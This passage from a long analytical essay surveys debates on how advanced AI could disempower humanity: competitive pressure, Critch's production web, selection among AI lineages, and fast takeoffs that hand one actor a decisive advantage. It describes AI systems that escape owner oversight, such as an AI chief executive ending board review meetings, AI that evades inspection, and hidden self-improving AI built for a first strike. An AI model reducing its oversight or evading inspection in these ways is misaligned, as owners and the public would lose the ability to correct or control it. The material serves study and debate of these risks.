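The paper argues that a warning would probably not be enough. Leaders already appoint bad advisers when better ones are available. A leader might also knowingly accept a hundred years of wealth and power in return for letting AI take over afterwards. If some leaders accepted such a bargain, the rest might have to do the same to keep up. Even leaders who all want a deal can fail to agree on how to divide the gains. Davidson thinks this kind of story still depends on misaligned AI, because a leader with fully aligned AI could hand over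 control and still get what they wanted.

Davidson also made the best case he could against his own position. Customers may prefer AI that flatters them, and companies may stop selling AI that criticises AI companies. Governments may want to hear that their arms race is justified. Eventually, even the people who run these companies might have no truthful AI to consult. Countries might also fail to verify each other's AI, since neither would let the other's system inspect its own until the other's system had passed an inspection. He found this case more convincing than he had expected, but still thought that employees would want the truth and that companies could keep honest models for their own use.

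His argument is strongest for a sudden disaster that would kill the leaders themselves. It is weaker if the danger is that ordinary people slowly lose their say, because a leader warned of this by a truthful adviser may not mind.

### Changing course in time

A gradual problem gives people time to respond, whereas a coup or an AI takeover might be impossible to reverse by the time anyone noticed it. Davidson thinks it makes sense to leave much of the work on the gradual problem until it is easier to see and AI can help solve it.

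Jedlička (2026), in *Why do we need social singularity?*, criticises writers on gradual disempowerment for leaving out resistance. In their accounts, he says, each change reinforces the next and society slides towards catastrophe without serious opposition, whereas real societies argue, organise and fight back. People also act on what they expect, as customers do when they withdraw their money from a sound bank because they believe it will fail. The expectation of very powerful AI could therefore cause an upheaval before the AI exists, which Jedlička calls a "social singularity". He is right that the scenario needs to account for opposition, but an upheaval could also end badly.

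Resistance also works best early. A strike against automation hurts employers only while they need the strikers, and a revolt frightens a ruler only while soldiers might join it. Drago and Laine accept that fear of revolt helped the people of Oman, but they expect AI surveillance to uncover plots and cheap drones to defeat uprisings. They also point out that a ruler who gives in once can return to repression later. Kulveit and colleagues likewise think the loss of influence could become effectively irreversible, because people would need influence over the economy and the state to win it back.

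Better tools for reaching agreements might help, but Drago and Laine expect AI to replace workers before those tools and the institutions to use them are ready. So they want to keep people economically useful for as long as possible, to give political reform time to catch up.

### Remedies and who holds the AI

Some of the proposed remedies work only if ordinary people have capable AI of their own. Others require a government that can tax and regulate whoever has capable AI.

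| Remedy | Proposed by | Does it need widely shared AI? |
|---|---|---|
| **AI delegates that represent people's interests** | Kulveit and colleagues | Yes, and they must keep up with the AI of firms and states |
| **Personal agents that earn their user an income** | Drago and Laine | Yes |
| **Open models and affordable local computing** | Drago and Laine | They are ways of sharing it |
| **Tools that assist workers instead of replacing them** | Drago and Laine | Partly, since small firms must be able to afford them |
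| **Progressive taxes on AI revenue** | Kulveit and colleagues | No |
| **Required human oversight** | Kulveit and colleagues | No |
| **A public fund that owns shares in automated firms** | Drago and Laine | No |
| **A ban on AI systems owning assets** | Drago and Laine | No |

Davidson adds a scheme that doesn't need widely shared AI either. The state would tax AI, give everyone a sum of money, and require them to invest it and live only on the returns. Their income then wouldn't depend on a new political decision every year, though they would still rely on the state to protect their property.

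Wide distribution has to mean more than cheap access to a chatbot. Drago and Laine give the example of an AI that can do a skilled job for $20,000 a year. At that price a company can replace an employee, but few employees can afford an AI of their own. They hope that competition from open models will push the price down. People with their own agents would also need to offer something that a company's AI lacked, such as their taste, private data or knowledge of local conditions. Drago and Laine expect these advantages to last for years but not forever, and hope that many people will own part of the AI economy by the time the advantages run out.

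Sharing powerful AI also gives it to criminals and terrorists. Drago and Laine fear that a single catastrophe would lead governments to take control of AI and concentrate power in their own hands. Their first priority is public funding for defences such as screening orders for synthetic DNA, monitoring sewage for new diseases and rewriting insecure software, so that governments have less reason to take AI away from everyone else.

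## The view that competition wears away human values

The fifth view is that the most powerful companies, states and AI systems will eventually be the ones that gave up the most to get ahead. A company that checks its decisions with its owners, pays for a park or refuses an unethical contract has less left over for growth than a company that does none of these things, and on this view such differences add up. People would face this competition even if they kept their property, their votes and AI of their own, and so escaped the loss of bargaining power that comes with losing their jobs.

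### The production web

The best-known version is a story by Andrew Critch, who co-wrote *ARCHES*. In *What Multipolar Failure Looks Like, and Robust Agent-Agnostic Processes (RAAPs)* (Critch, 2021), software firms start selling an AI assistant that reads a company's accounts and messages and recommends more profitable decisions. Managers let it run their staff, and companies that keep human managers fall behind. The most automated companies, in construction, materials and utilities, increasingly trade with each other because they close deals faster than anyone else. Critch calls these companies the production web. Within a few years they have replaced nearly all their workers, with generous retirement packages, and can run without any outside input.

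At first people are delighted, because goods have never been so cheap. The companies stop using banks, which are too slow for them, and auditors can no longer follow what the companies are doing. Even the directors can't tell whether the companies serve people or merely keep them content. Nobody can win a case against the companies, because competition law mainly covers harm to consumers. By the time everyone agrees that something is wrong, people depend on the companies for their basic needs and can't shut them down. The companies go on using up farmland, oxygen and drinking water, none of which machines need, until humanity dies out.

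Critch tells the story several times with different details but the same ending. In one version, software automates engineers before managers. In another, the banks automate too, and governments demand regular reports. Some countries then relax their rules to attract the companies, and stricter countries have to follow or lose importance.

Critch calls this kind of process "robust" and "agent-agnostic", meaning it continues regardless of who performs each step. His example is a group walking to a restaurant. If one person wanders off, they hurry back, and it hardly matters who is in front. It can be easier to persuade the whole group to eat elsewhere than to persuade one member. Similarly, Critch thinks that fixing or closing one AI company may achieve little unless something also reduces the competitive pressure on all of them. The versions of his story end alike because he wrote them that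 way, so they explain the pressure but aren't evidence of its strength.

### Which decision would be wrong?

Paul Christiano challenged the story in the comments. Put as an argument, it has five steps:

1. Companies have to automate to survive.
2. Automated companies move faster if they consult their owners less.
3. Each board therefore gives up some control.
4. The companies drift away from what their owners want.
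5. Together they destroy things that people need to live.

Christiano accepted that competition would make companies automate and invest heavily, but argued that a company whose AI was aligned with its shareholders could do both and still pay them the proceeds or spend the money as they wished. Competition may determine how much everyone invests without determining what they eventually do with the wealth. He asked Critch to name a decision in which an aligned company would act against its owners. If oxygen were running out, an AI working for people would surely try as hard to secure it as to secure electricity.

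Critch answered with the example of a company run by an AI chief executive. At first, the AI meets the board regularly so that the directors can correct it. But the meetings slow the company down, and its rivals have stopped holding them. The AI warns that its decisions will fit the board's wishes less well without the meetings, and the board tells it to stop the meetings anyway. The boards of the competing companies are in the same position as the two states with missiles. They would all prefer that every board kept its meetings, but they fail to agree on this, and competition law may make agreement harder.

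Christiano replied that this was a textbook case of misalignment. Alignment researchers are trying to prevent AI that keeps its owners happy from day to day while moving ever further from what they want. A company could act quickly all year and still hand over the money when its shareholders asked.

Christiano is right that the AI in Critch's story is no longer broadly aligned by the end. Before the drinkable water runs out, it has to ignore something its owners plainly want. The story does establish a smaller point that matters for this scenario, that competition can lead owners to supervise their AI less closely than they would like. Alignment may therefore need upkeep even after researchers have learned how to achieve it.

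Another commenter added a case that involves no drift. A company may raise its share price by polluting the place where its shareholders live, which leaves them worse off even though their shares are worth more. The AI has done what the company asked, and the harm is an ordinary externality, which a government could tax or forbid if it were still able to.

### Small errors and small costs

Critch also objected to calling AI simply "aligned" or "misaligned". He treats alignment as a matter of degree and thinks it dangerous to round a number slightly below 1 up to 1. Multiplying 0.9999 by itself a million times gives almost zero (about 4 × 10⁻⁴⁴).

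The arithmetic is correct, but it applies to companies only if errors build on each other. Suppose each decision preserves 99.99% of what the owners want, and the next decision starts from there. About 90% is left after 1,000 decisions and 37% after 10,000. If the owners correct the accumulated errors after every 1,000 decisions, the figure never falls below about 90%. Critch's number therefore depends on his claim that boards will stop checking. One participant suspected that this was the real disagreement. If a small team can check an AI in a couple of days, checking is probably practical for boards. If a check takes a large fraction of the effort of training the AI, many will skip it.

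Christiano thought the cost of keeping human values would be too small to matter for a very long time. Suppose most owners reinvest 99% of their income and one reinvests only 95%, which leaves five times as much for everything else. Christiano estimated that the second owner's share of the economy would fall by about half by the time the economy had grown 10,000-fold. If the growth rate of wealth is proportional to the fraction reinvested, the loss is closer to a third, since 10,000^(95/99) is about 6,900. Either way, that owner is thousands of times richer than before, and taxes and wars redistribute far more wealth than this.

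Critch expected a larger gap early on, when speed matters most. He imagined two cultures that both want to preserve human values. A group that cares only about efficiency emerges in one of them and makes that culture more productive. The other culture copies the group to keep up. Each change is too small to make the leaders of the two cultures meet and agree on limits. Christiano asked why the efficient group would outcompete people who invested just as hard but cared about other things.

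Critch suggested that groups with one simple shared aim, such as production, might cooperate with each other more easily than whole countries do. Christiano applied this to American and Chinese widget makers. They could make more widgets if they shared their methods, but an American firm that gave its methods away would lose to one that sold them. Critch replied that two monopolies might still charge each other less if both gained. But that is ordinary trade, which would enrich the countries too, so it doesn't explain how the firms would come to overpower the countries, and this is the weakest part of his case.

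Carl Shulman, another researcher who writes about the long-term future, argued that governments could intervene. A few powers control much of the world economy, and they have regulated companies and invaded small countries over far less than human extinction. Like Davidson, he thought honest AI advisers would warn governments in time to make a deal. He acknowledged that this could change if AI let tiny firms or countries match the great powers. Critch still put the chance of a fatal race to the bottom between cultures this century at 10% or more.

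### AI that people choose to keep

Competition does not always favour ruthless AI. *The Evolutionary Origin of Values* (2026) argues that animals became selfish because they had to compete for resources, whereas people select AI for being useful. On this account, nothing in the way AI develops would give it a desire for power. This is a good answer to the assumption that every intelligent system wants to dominate, but it holds only while people do the selecting. Even then, an AI can be very useful to its buyer while harming everyone else.

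Lo and Zhao (2026), in *The Coevolution and Coexistence of Humans and AI*, built a mathematical model of when selection favours AI that helps people. The model contains lineages of AI, each made up of copies that share the same technology. A copy either spends some of its resources on helping people or spends everything on making more copies. In normal times, copies that help people multiply more slowly. But copies that share technology can all fail at once, and people may then prefer to restore the ones that helped them. Over the long run, the lineage with the fastest compound growth across good and bad years is the one that spreads.

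A small example with invented numbers shows how this works. In a normal year, selfish copies multiply by 2 and helpful copies by 1.5. One year in ten, a shared failure strikes. People restore all the helpful copies, but only 1% of the selfish ones survive. If a fraction f of the copies are helpful, the lineage grows over ten years by a factor of

(2 − 0.5f)⁹ × (0.01 + 0.99f)

The lineage grows fastest when f, the share of helpful copies, is about 0.39. Helpful copies insure the lineage against failures, so a mixture does better than all helpful or all selfish copies. Suppose the AI then learns to repair itself, and half of the selfish copies survive a failure. The last bracket becomes (0.5 + 0.5f), and the lineage now grows fastest with no helpful copies.

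| Helpful copies | Growth if AI relies on people for repairs | Growth if AI can repair itself |
|---|---|---|
| **None** | 5-fold | 256-fold |
| **Half** | 78-fold | 115-fold |
| **All** | 38-fold | 38-fold |

Lo and Zhao find other ways the insurance can fail. People have to tell helpful AI from selfish AI, but judging carefully takes effort and benefits everyone, so many will be tempted to leave it to others. A growing AI population can also outgrow people's limited capacity for repairs. If governments force AI to be helpful, selection can undo this once the restrictions end, and very harsh penalties may favour AI that evades inspection. Even if some helpfulness survives, it may be too little to keep humanity alive.

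The model's results are more encouraging for AI that can't repair itself. A shrinking human population then weakens the AI too, so under the model's assumptions AI can't drive people to extinction. The model is theoretical, and nobody has measured the quantities in it, but it gives a reason to track how much AI systems still need people to recover and spread.

### The dream time

The economist Robin Hanson expects competition to return in the longer run, even without AI companies that slip out of control. In *This is the Dream Time* (Hanson, 2009), he argues that people now live in a brief, unusual period when wealth has grown faster than population. This wealth lets them keep beliefs and habits that do nothing to help them survive or multiply, including having few children. He calls the period a dream time, after the Aboriginal Australian idea of an age that sets a people's values and laws.

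Hanson expects population to catch up with wealth until most people live near subsistence, as their distant ancestors did, unless a strong central authority prevents it. His first reason is that growth has to end. Even if income doubled only once a century, it would grow by a factor of about 10³⁰⁰⁰ in a million years, and the galaxy contains only about 10⁷⁰ atoms. His second reason is that some groups, such as the Hutterites, a religious community in North America, have many more children than their neighbours. A group that makes up a thousandth of the population and grows by 2% a year would match a stable majority in about 350 years, if its children stayed and had large families themselves.

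Hanson doesn't consider this a tragedy. He thinks these descendants would be basically happy, and he accepts that evolution will change their values. But in *Dreamtime Drift* (Hanson, 2024), he admits he had not thought much about how painful a return to stronger selection might be. One reader of the original essay doubted that people would stay free to have as many children as they liked, since those in power tend to restrict reproduction where it causes trouble. Hanson's limit on growth is hard to dispute, but it applies over thousands or millions of years, and his forecast of subsistence depends on nobody controlling population in all that time.

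AI could shorten the wait. Raising a child takes about twenty years, while copying a digital mind might take seconds.

### From a gentle takeoff to a bad end

Raemon, who complained about the word "slow", used Hanson's reasoning in a 2025 post on the forum LessWrong. The post argues against people who imagine that business will carry on more or less as usual, only faster, and that things will turn out all right. Raemon grants them a good deal:

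- Takeoff is smooth, and no government or treaty stops or controls it worldwide.
- Superintelligent AI is moderately likely to be somewhat nice.
- Researchers can run many useful experiments on AI of roughly human ability.
- They become better at controlling stronger AI, and use it to build defences that catch any system trying to improve itself explosively.
- At the start, Earth is a protected zone, and something like property rights exists.

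But Raemon assumes only partial alignment. In the post, nobody solves alignment well enough to trust the most capable AI before groups of powerful, partly aligned systems dominate the solar system.

According to this argument, anyone can copy and modify digital minds, so many different kinds will soon exist. At least one kind will want to expand as fast as it can, and one is enough to start the process. Its copies share this wish and gather more resources than minds that are content with less. At first there is plenty for everybody, but eventually everything within reach is claimed or contested. No single authority can stop this process, so later generations increasingly consist of whatever expands best. Because these minds think hundreds or thousands of times faster than people, a great deal of evolution happens in a few years.

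Raemon uses *Factorio*, a computer game about building factories on an alien planet, to show how decent people might come to take what belongs to others. While playing, Raemon tried not to harm the native creatures, but the only known oil lay under one of their colonies. Raemon showed more restraint than real empires often did and went to great trouble to find another oil field, but kept noticing how much easier everything would be without the creatures.

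Raemon guesses that within 10 to 80 years, most biological humans would have died or died out, become digital minds without clearly agreeing to it, or had to give up their humanity faster than they wanted. This might matter less if their successors led good lives, but Raemon isn't sure the successors would be conscious, since a mind may be able to plan without feeling anything.

The steps support the direction of change better than its timing. The figures of 10 or 80 years come only from the assumption that everything will happen very fast, and Raemon admits to being very uncertain. The argument also assumes AI that is less well aligned than in this scenario. One reader pointed out that many optimists expect AI to turn out aligned even if nobody can prove in advance that it will be. Raemon agreed that this was a different position, which the post didn't address.

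Even fully obedient AI wouldn't remove the danger entirely. Readers noted that human beings ran the colonial empires, and that AI which follows orders could give its most ruthless owners an advantage. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* similarly warns that newly valuable resources may go to whoever is most willing to grab them first. It also notes that competition without coercion has driven much of human progress, so it matters whether rivals can take things from each other.

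### What it costs to keep human values

Christiano's belief that human values take few resources to keep rests partly on an older argument by Shulman, who imagines two civilisations that start colonising an empty universe at the same time. The Eudaimonians want to fill it with people leading happy lives, while the Locusts only want to spread as quickly as possible. Shulman argues that the Eudaimonians could spread almost as fast, even though the Locusts devote no resources to happiness.

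Shulman replies that the Eudaimonians can spread first and build their good lives later. Each probe needs fuel, engines, factories and a huge store of knowledge anyway. An instruction to create happy lives after the expansion would add perhaps a billionth to the stored data and might slow the probe by a trillionth. Over 10 billion light years, the Eudaimonians would fall behind the Locusts by a hundredth of a light year, which is less than the difference that accidents such as meteorite strikes would make.

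Because the universe is expanding, only galaxies within some billions of light years are reachable, so the race will end before a handicap of a trillionth can add up, though it would matter if the race went on forever. The Eudaimonians' values also don't have to change along the way. Computers can compare several copies of an instruction and correct the errors, so they can avoid the kind of mutations that living things undergo when they reproduce.

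Hanson agreed that this could work for a civilisation patient enough to compete as hard as everyone else before enjoying anything, but thought it would take a lot of self-control. Shulman answered that building patience into a probe is easier than finding a patient human. Another critic pointed out that the Eudaimonians must also be able to defend what they have settled, or they will spend everything on weapons.

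Shulman's argument is convincing about values that can be satisfied later, but living people can't wait a few billion years while their machines compete, because they need food, air and land throughout. Their needs are still small compared with what is available, since Earth receives only about one part in two billion of the sun's light. So if people die out, it is unlikely to be because sparing them takes too many resources. Raemon worries that eventually nobody strong enough to protect them will want to.

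### Rivals who won't make a deal

Capable AI systems could see this coming and agree to prevent it. Burning galaxies to travel slightly faster is wasteful even for most of those who do it, and very intelligent agents ought to find a way to stop. Raemon accepts that such an agreement would solve the problem, but those who care about something besides expansion must make it while they are still strong enough to enforce it. If they wait a year, fast-thinking minds may have lived through centuries of selection. Ammann's coalitions would have to form early for the same reason.

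The philosopher Joe Carlsmith explains why some races are harder to stop than others in *Video and transcript of talk on can goodness compete* (Carlsmith, 2025). He is fairly optimistic about stopping arms races, since both sides would gain from a deal. A Locust wants only to expand, so it gains nothing from a deal to slow down. Christiano had suggested that good agents can usually copy whatever strategy works for their rivals and differ only in how they use the winnings, as the Eudaimonians do. Carlsmith notes that this may fail if good agents refuse to lie or cause suffering, stop to think while others act, or have fragile human beings to protect.

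The remaining option against Locusts is to stop anyone from creating them, or to keep them weak. That could mean limits on reproduction, military power or settling in space, which somebody would have to enforce everywhere. Carlsmith finds this frightening because such an authority could become a tyranny or prevent all further discovery. He still thinks the best futures probably require a good deal of this enforcement. He adds that a world of Locusts might not be entirely worthless, since they would have to be intelligent enough to build spaceships and might be conscious.

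How much control is necessary depends on the offence-defence balance in space. If settled regions are easy to defend, people can live beside Locusts without having to grow faster than they do. One commenter put the chance that defence has the advantage at about 80%, and concluded that ignoring Locusts altogether would lose only about a fifth of the future's value. Carlsmith was surprised by how confidently people make such claims about a kind of war nobody has fought.

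### Muddling through

Some people accept that selection is dangerous but still prefer to deal with problems as they arise. One of Raemon's readers imagined somebody in 1712 who saw an early steam engine and wanted to ensure that everything it led to went well. That person might have foreseen steam-powered mills and ships, but not nuclear weapons or the internet. The reader argued that any detailed plan would have failed, and that carrying out part of it would probably have made things worse. The reader also feared that a power strong enough to stop evolution would end up in cruel hands, with no possibility of escape.

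Raemon agreed that long-range planning has a poor record. Communism was one attempt to plan a way through the industrial revolution, and by Raemon's account, the inventor of the cotton gin hoped it would make slavery less harsh, but it greatly expanded slavery instead. Still, someone who saw the first steam train and didn't expect enormous changes would have been even more wrong. Raemon thought people could at least work out what a lasting safeguard would have to do, and admitted that any route to one would involve some muddling through. The reader had no other way to stop selection. They argued that trying to do more than muddle through would probably make a good outcome harder to reach, but didn't claim that muddling through was likely to end well.

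## The view that takeoff will be fast and one actor will lead

On the sixth view, people won't have time to muddle through, negotiate treaties, make reforms or build the coalitions that Ammann hopes for. Once AI can do AI research, each generation will build a better one within months or weeks, and whoever is ahead at that point will pull further ahead of everyone else. A slow, widely shared takeoff might never happen, or it might last only a few years before a fast one begins.

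### AI that builds better AI

AI already writes most of the code inside the companies that develop it, and these companies are trying to automate the rest of their research. In *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?*, Chan, Winter and colleagues (2026) describe a possible feedback loop: as AI gets better at research, it enlarges the company's research workforce, which then produces better AI. If AI with an expert's ability cost no more to run than today's systems, a single leading developer could run the equivalent of at least several million top researchers, compared with the thousands such companies employ now. Chan and colleagues focus on software because a company can use better software almost immediately, while better chips need new factories.

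The process can also slow down, because researchers find the easy ideas first and each improvement takes more work than the one before. In an invented example, AI does all the research and the first doubling of software quality takes six months. The better software lets the company run twice as many AI researchers on the same chips. The second doubling then takes 4.5 months if it needs 1.5 times as much work as the first, but nine months if it needs three times as much.

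| Work needed for each doubling, compared with the last | 1st doubling | 2nd | 3rd | 4th |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **1.5 times as much** | 6 months | 4.5 months | 3.4 months | 2.5 months |
| **Twice as much** | 6 months | 6 months | 6 months | 6 months |
| **Three times as much** | 6 months | 9 months | 13.5 months | 20 months |

Progress speeds up only if each doubling of software quality takes less than twice as much work as the last. Researchers use the letter r for the number of times quality doubles when total research input doubles, so progress speeds up only if r is greater than 1. In the table, r is about 1.7 in the top row, 1 in the middle row and 0.6 in the bottom row.

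Chan and colleagues cite estimates of r for three areas of AI research, with central values between 1.2 and 1.9. From the averages, they calculate that progress would become ten times faster within about a year and a half of full automation, if nothing else slowed it. One of these averages implies that twice as many researchers make progress about 2.6 times as fast, which is odd because researchers often duplicate each other's work. If doubling the number of researchers only doubled the pace and r stayed the same, the tenfold speed-up would take nearly two years.

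The estimates are uncertain. For two of the three areas, the plausible range includes values well below 1. The data also come from years when companies were buying far more computing power, so some of the progress attributed to researchers may be due to the extra chips. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* puts the chance of a self-sustaining software loop at roughly 50%.

A newer model, from Tadepalli (2026), *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion*, gives almost the same odds. In this model, AI can improve as a researcher by becoming capable of more research tasks or by doing more work with the same computing power. Both kinds of improvement have to be fast enough for an intelligence explosion, because more efficient AI would still have to wait for people to do the tasks it can't, and a company whose AI learned every task without becoming more efficient would have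 to spread the same chips over more work. On a scale where each must exceed 1, Tadepalli's central estimates are 3.45 for capability and only 1.07 for efficiency.

Progress took off in 49% of Tadepalli's simulations, including 85% of the fifth with the fastest efficiency gains and none of the fifth with the slowest. Existing estimates of how fast efficiency is improving differ by a factor of ten, so the 49% mostly reflects uncertainty about that rate.

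Even if progress takes off, it has to level out eventually. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* suggests the limit is far off, since by some measures language models need very roughly 100,000 times as much computation to learn as people do. Closing that gap would take about 17 doublings in efficiency.

### What a six-month lead is worth

Power can become concentrated even after a gradual start. Suppose one company is six months ahead of its nearest rival, which follows exactly the same path. If capability doubles every year, the leader is 2^0.5, or about 1.4, times as capable as the rival. If capability doubles every month, the same six-month lead makes it 2^6, or 64, times as capable.

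*The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* (Ord 2026) lists this widening gap as one possible reason to restrict self-improving AI, because the gap makes a winner-take-all contest more likely. Gaps between countries would widen in the same way if their economies grew at an accelerating rate.

Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher who now runs the AI Futures Project, made the best-known case that a slow takeoff could still produce one winner. In *Soft takeoff can still lead to decisive strategic advantage* (Kokotajlo, 2019), he disputed the common belief that trade, theft of ideas and alliances against the leader would keep power balanced. He thought that a country 30 years ahead during the industrial revolution could probably have taken over the world. If AI makes progress 10 to 100 times faster, a lead of four months to three years might be enough, and technology companies often have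 leads that long.

A few months later he found a mistake in this argument, which he explains in *Review of Soft Takeoff Can Still Lead to DSA* (decisive strategic advantage). When everyone speeds up, a lead measured in months shrinks unless the leader also gets further ahead in ideas. Suppose that capability doubles with every 100 new ideas, and the leader knows 50 ideas that its rival doesn't. If both speed up from 100 ideas a year to 100 a month, the rival goes from six months behind to two weeks behind, and the leader is still only 1.4 times as capable. To be 64 times as capable, the leader would need 600 ideas that the rival lacked.

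The gap depends heavily on where the leader's ideas come from. If they are mostly public, the rival gets them too, and the gap stays near 50. If the leader's own AI produces them and the company keeps them secret, the gap can grow to 600. Kokotajlo concluded that a decisive advantage is less likely when research is more widely spread. But he guessed that a company doing 30% of the important research at the start of a takeoff lasting several years would probably gain one. Automated research makes this easier to imagine, because most of the new researchers would be AIs running on the company's own computers.

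Christiano agreed with Kokotajlo that a major country might pull far enough ahead to win a war easily, but he doubted that a company could. Kokotajlo replied that a company wouldn't have to fight the US government if it could use lobbying and activism, backed by better technology, to take over from within.

### Larsen's three cases

Thomas Larsen, who wrote AI 2027 with Kokotajlo and others, distinguishes three ways takeoff could go. In a sudden takeoff, AI has little effect until it does most AI research, and then improves explosively. In a continuous takeoff, AI improves just as explosively, but has already changed the economy considerably by then. In a lastingly slow takeoff, AI keeps improving at a steady rate even after it does most of the research, perhaps because computing power runs short.

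Larsen expects worlds with many powerful actors to come mostly from takeoffs that stay slow. In a sudden takeoff, the first AI to make the jump wins, while in a continuous one, small differences in research ability compound until one project is far ahead. A continuous takeoff could easily count as slow by Christiano's growth test and still end with one winner.

Larsen thinks takeoff is unlikely to stay slow. Running an AI costs much less than training it, so a company can run a great many copies, and AI whose skills differ from people's should notice easy improvements that people have missed. A reader replied that AI systems might themselves choose to go slowly, agreeing not to build stronger successors too quickly because they couldn't be sure the successors would share their goals.

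Larsen's claim about continuous takeoff is too strong if ideas leak. The outcome also depends on how quickly a leader could use its advantage. The philosophers Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein describe this with three lengths of time: how far behind the rival is, how long the leader needs to prepare an attack, and how long the rival needs to prepare a defence. The leader wins if it can attack before the rival has caught up and prepared its defence. If the rival is 60 days behind and needs 3 days to prepare a defence, it can't stop an attack that takes 6 days to prepare. If it is only 15 days behind and the attack takes 30 days to prepare, its defence is ready 12 days before the attack.

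In Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein's model, the length of the takeoff makes no difference as long as it is the same for both sides. A slow takeoff therefore protects the rival only if it shortens the lag or makes attacks harder. Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein had in mind AI systems that seek power for themselves, but the calculation is the same for an obedient AI whose owner wants to strike first.

### Why someone might strike first

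*If we solve alignment, do we die anyway?* describes a world in which more and more people have AI that follows orders and can improve itself. The essay predicts that developers will build such AI because it seems easier than giving AI good values of its own, and because people who run AI projects like power. In a slow takeoff, the first owners would find it hard to stop others from catching up. Their AI would have to use ordinary methods, such as hacking into rival projects, and these might fail or even start a nuclear war.

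Eventually, one of the many owners might tell their AI to hide, build robot factories underground or far from Earth, and improve itself until it has a weapon nobody can stop. A successful surprise attack leaves the victim unable to retaliate, so the threat of retaliation, which can restrain two racing states, no longer works. Even an owner who would prefer peace then has a reason to attack before somebody worse does.

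The risk of an attack rises with the number of owners. Suppose each owner has an independent 1% chance of ordering an attack in any given year. The chance that at least one does so is about 5% a year with five owners, 18% with 20, and 87% with 200. The essay compares this with nuclear weapons, which nine countries have so far possessed without destroying the world. It suggests that a handful of governments could survive with self-improving AI for a while, but not indefinitely.

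After discussing the essay with readers, its author concluded that the first owners would probably see the danger and try to stop AI from spreading, even at considerable risk. The hope is that they would declare a worldwide ban on further development, share the benefits so that other governments accepted the ban, and use their AI to enforce it with as little force as possible. If they succeeded, people might still share the benefits of AI widely, but not the most powerful AI itself.

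One reader objected that a slow takeoff would bring years of visible upheaval, so governments and the public probably wouldn't let things get that far. The reply was that the argument only requires people to make some bad decisions, which they do all the time, not to ignore the danger.

The essay has less support for its assumption that the first attacker would probably win. An attacker would have to defeat all the other owners, whose AI would be looking for hidden factories. Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein point out that in computer security, the balance between attack and defence can depend on how much each side spends. An attacker on a small budget needs to find only one hole the defender has missed, but a defender with a large enough budget may find and fix nearly every hole.

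Fear of losing can cause a war even if nobody is sure of winning. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* gives the example of a nuclear power that is about to have an effective missile defence. Once the defence works, that country could attack without fearing retaliation, so a rival may feel pressure to strike before then. An obedient AI could therefore help start a war by successfully designing a missile defence.

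### An AI that enforces the treaty

The AI 2027 team describes a possible way out, in which rival powers jointly build an AI to enforce a treaty between them. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* describes similar "treaty bots" that both sides could check before relying on them. This would give states an outside enforcer for their promises to each other, which they lack today. Davidson worries that neither country would let the other's AI inspect its own. Building the treaty AI together would help with this too, since both countries could watch it being made.

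But the new AI would have to be strong enough to stop either government from breaking the treaty. Its makers would then have created a single dominant actor after all, although one that served both governments. They would need to be very confident that it was aligned, and it might keep enforcing the treaty after both countries regretted signing it.

Kokotajlo and his co-authors have also proposed a policy roadmap, *AI 2040*, which he discussed with Lawfare. It starts with the United States and China showing each other much of their AI research, so that neither feels it has to race and both can delay superintelligence. They would have to begin before either side had a lead it didn't want to give up.

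### Limits on computing power and time

Researchers also need computing power to test their ideas. *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?* (2025) examines whether research labour and computing power are complements, meaning that more of one is of little use without more of the other. If they are, progress fades no matter how many AI researchers there are. For example, a company with enough chips for 100 large experiments a month can't run more, even if its AI proposes a million.

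According to Chan and colleagues, the limited data suggest that software alone couldn't produce an explosion if experiments have to grow in step with the largest models. Nobody knows yet whether they do. Researchers can already predict some results for large models from very small ones, and AI might improve these predictions. Tadepalli's 49% comes from a model that includes only the computing power that runs the AI researchers, not what they need for experiments or training, so the true chance could be lower.

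Training a model also takes time. If the top row of the table above continued forever, software quality would double infinitely many times within 24 months. Ord shows that this requires the time to build each generation to shrink rapidly towards zero. Large training runs can now take three months or more, and at three months each, 24 months would allow only eight generations. Companies can avoid some of the delay by improving a model they have already trained, though it isn't clear how far this can go.

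Ord's result rules out infinite growth, but growth could still be dangerous. If each generation took three months but brought a larger improvement than the last, progress could be faster than exponential. Ord himself told Wiblin in an interview recorded in July 2026 that self-improvement probably wouldn't cause an intelligence explosion.

### Catching up with the leader

Rivals have so far stayed fairly close. In June 2026, Axios' *Behind the Curtain* called America's lead in AI "real but shrinking" and argued that every attempt to protect it gives other countries another reason to find a way around. The Cipher Brief's *The AI Race Won't Be Won by the Best Model* cites assessments that put open Chinese models about three to six months behind the best American ones.

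A three-month lag matters little if capability doubles every year, but if capability doubled every month, it would leave a rival with an eighth of the leader's capability. Comparisons of released models can make a lead look smaller than it is, because companies use their newest systems internally first. The figures show that ideas spread quickly now, while companies sell their best models and staff move between companies. A company might stop selling its best models if it believed it was close to a decisive advantage, although it would lose that income.

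### From a lead to control

An actor with much better AI would still have to make others obey. Sam Winter-Levy and Nikita Lalwani of the Carnegie Endowment told Rodriguez in a podcast interview that nuclear weapons would make this very difficult. A country can't rehearse a first strike on its real target, so it can hardly be certain of success. AI doesn't make it easier to destroy a command bunker 700 metres underground. A strike that destroyed 95% of an enemy's 300 weapons would still leave 15, enough to destroy 15 cities. They think the most plausible way to prevent retaliation is a cyberattack on the networks between leaders and their weapons.

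A large enough technological lead might change this. Nuclear submarines deter attacks because they are hard to find. OpenAI considers what would happen if AI made research on detecting them ten times faster from 2030. The United States plans to build twelve submarines in its new Columbia class. Before the last one was first deployed, detection technology would already be fifty years ahead of what planners had expected by the end of that submarine's life. But a country would still have to build the sensors and place them across the oceans, where its rivals might notice them.

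The fast view thus requires both an intelligence explosion and a leader that keeps its ideas secret, turns them into weapons or political influence, and acts before its rivals respond. A leader that tried this and failed could still do enormous damage.

### Slow and fast takeoff compared

The slow and fast views differ largely in how much time people would have to make decisions. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* presents a thought experiment in which the twentieth century happens ten times as fast. The Cuban missile crisis would have lasted 31 hours, and President Kennedy would have had 20 minutes to decide how to answer the Soviet ultimatum. His brother Robert, who took part in the negotiations, thought they would have chosen a much riskier course if they'd had only a day to decide.

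A single leader would also face fewer collective action problems. It could cut the world's emissions without persuading anyone to sign a treaty, but no one could force it to.

| | Slow takeoff with many actors | Fast takeoff with one leader |
|---|---|---|
| **Speed** | AI changes the world over years or decades | AI improves explosively within months, perhaps after a gradual start |
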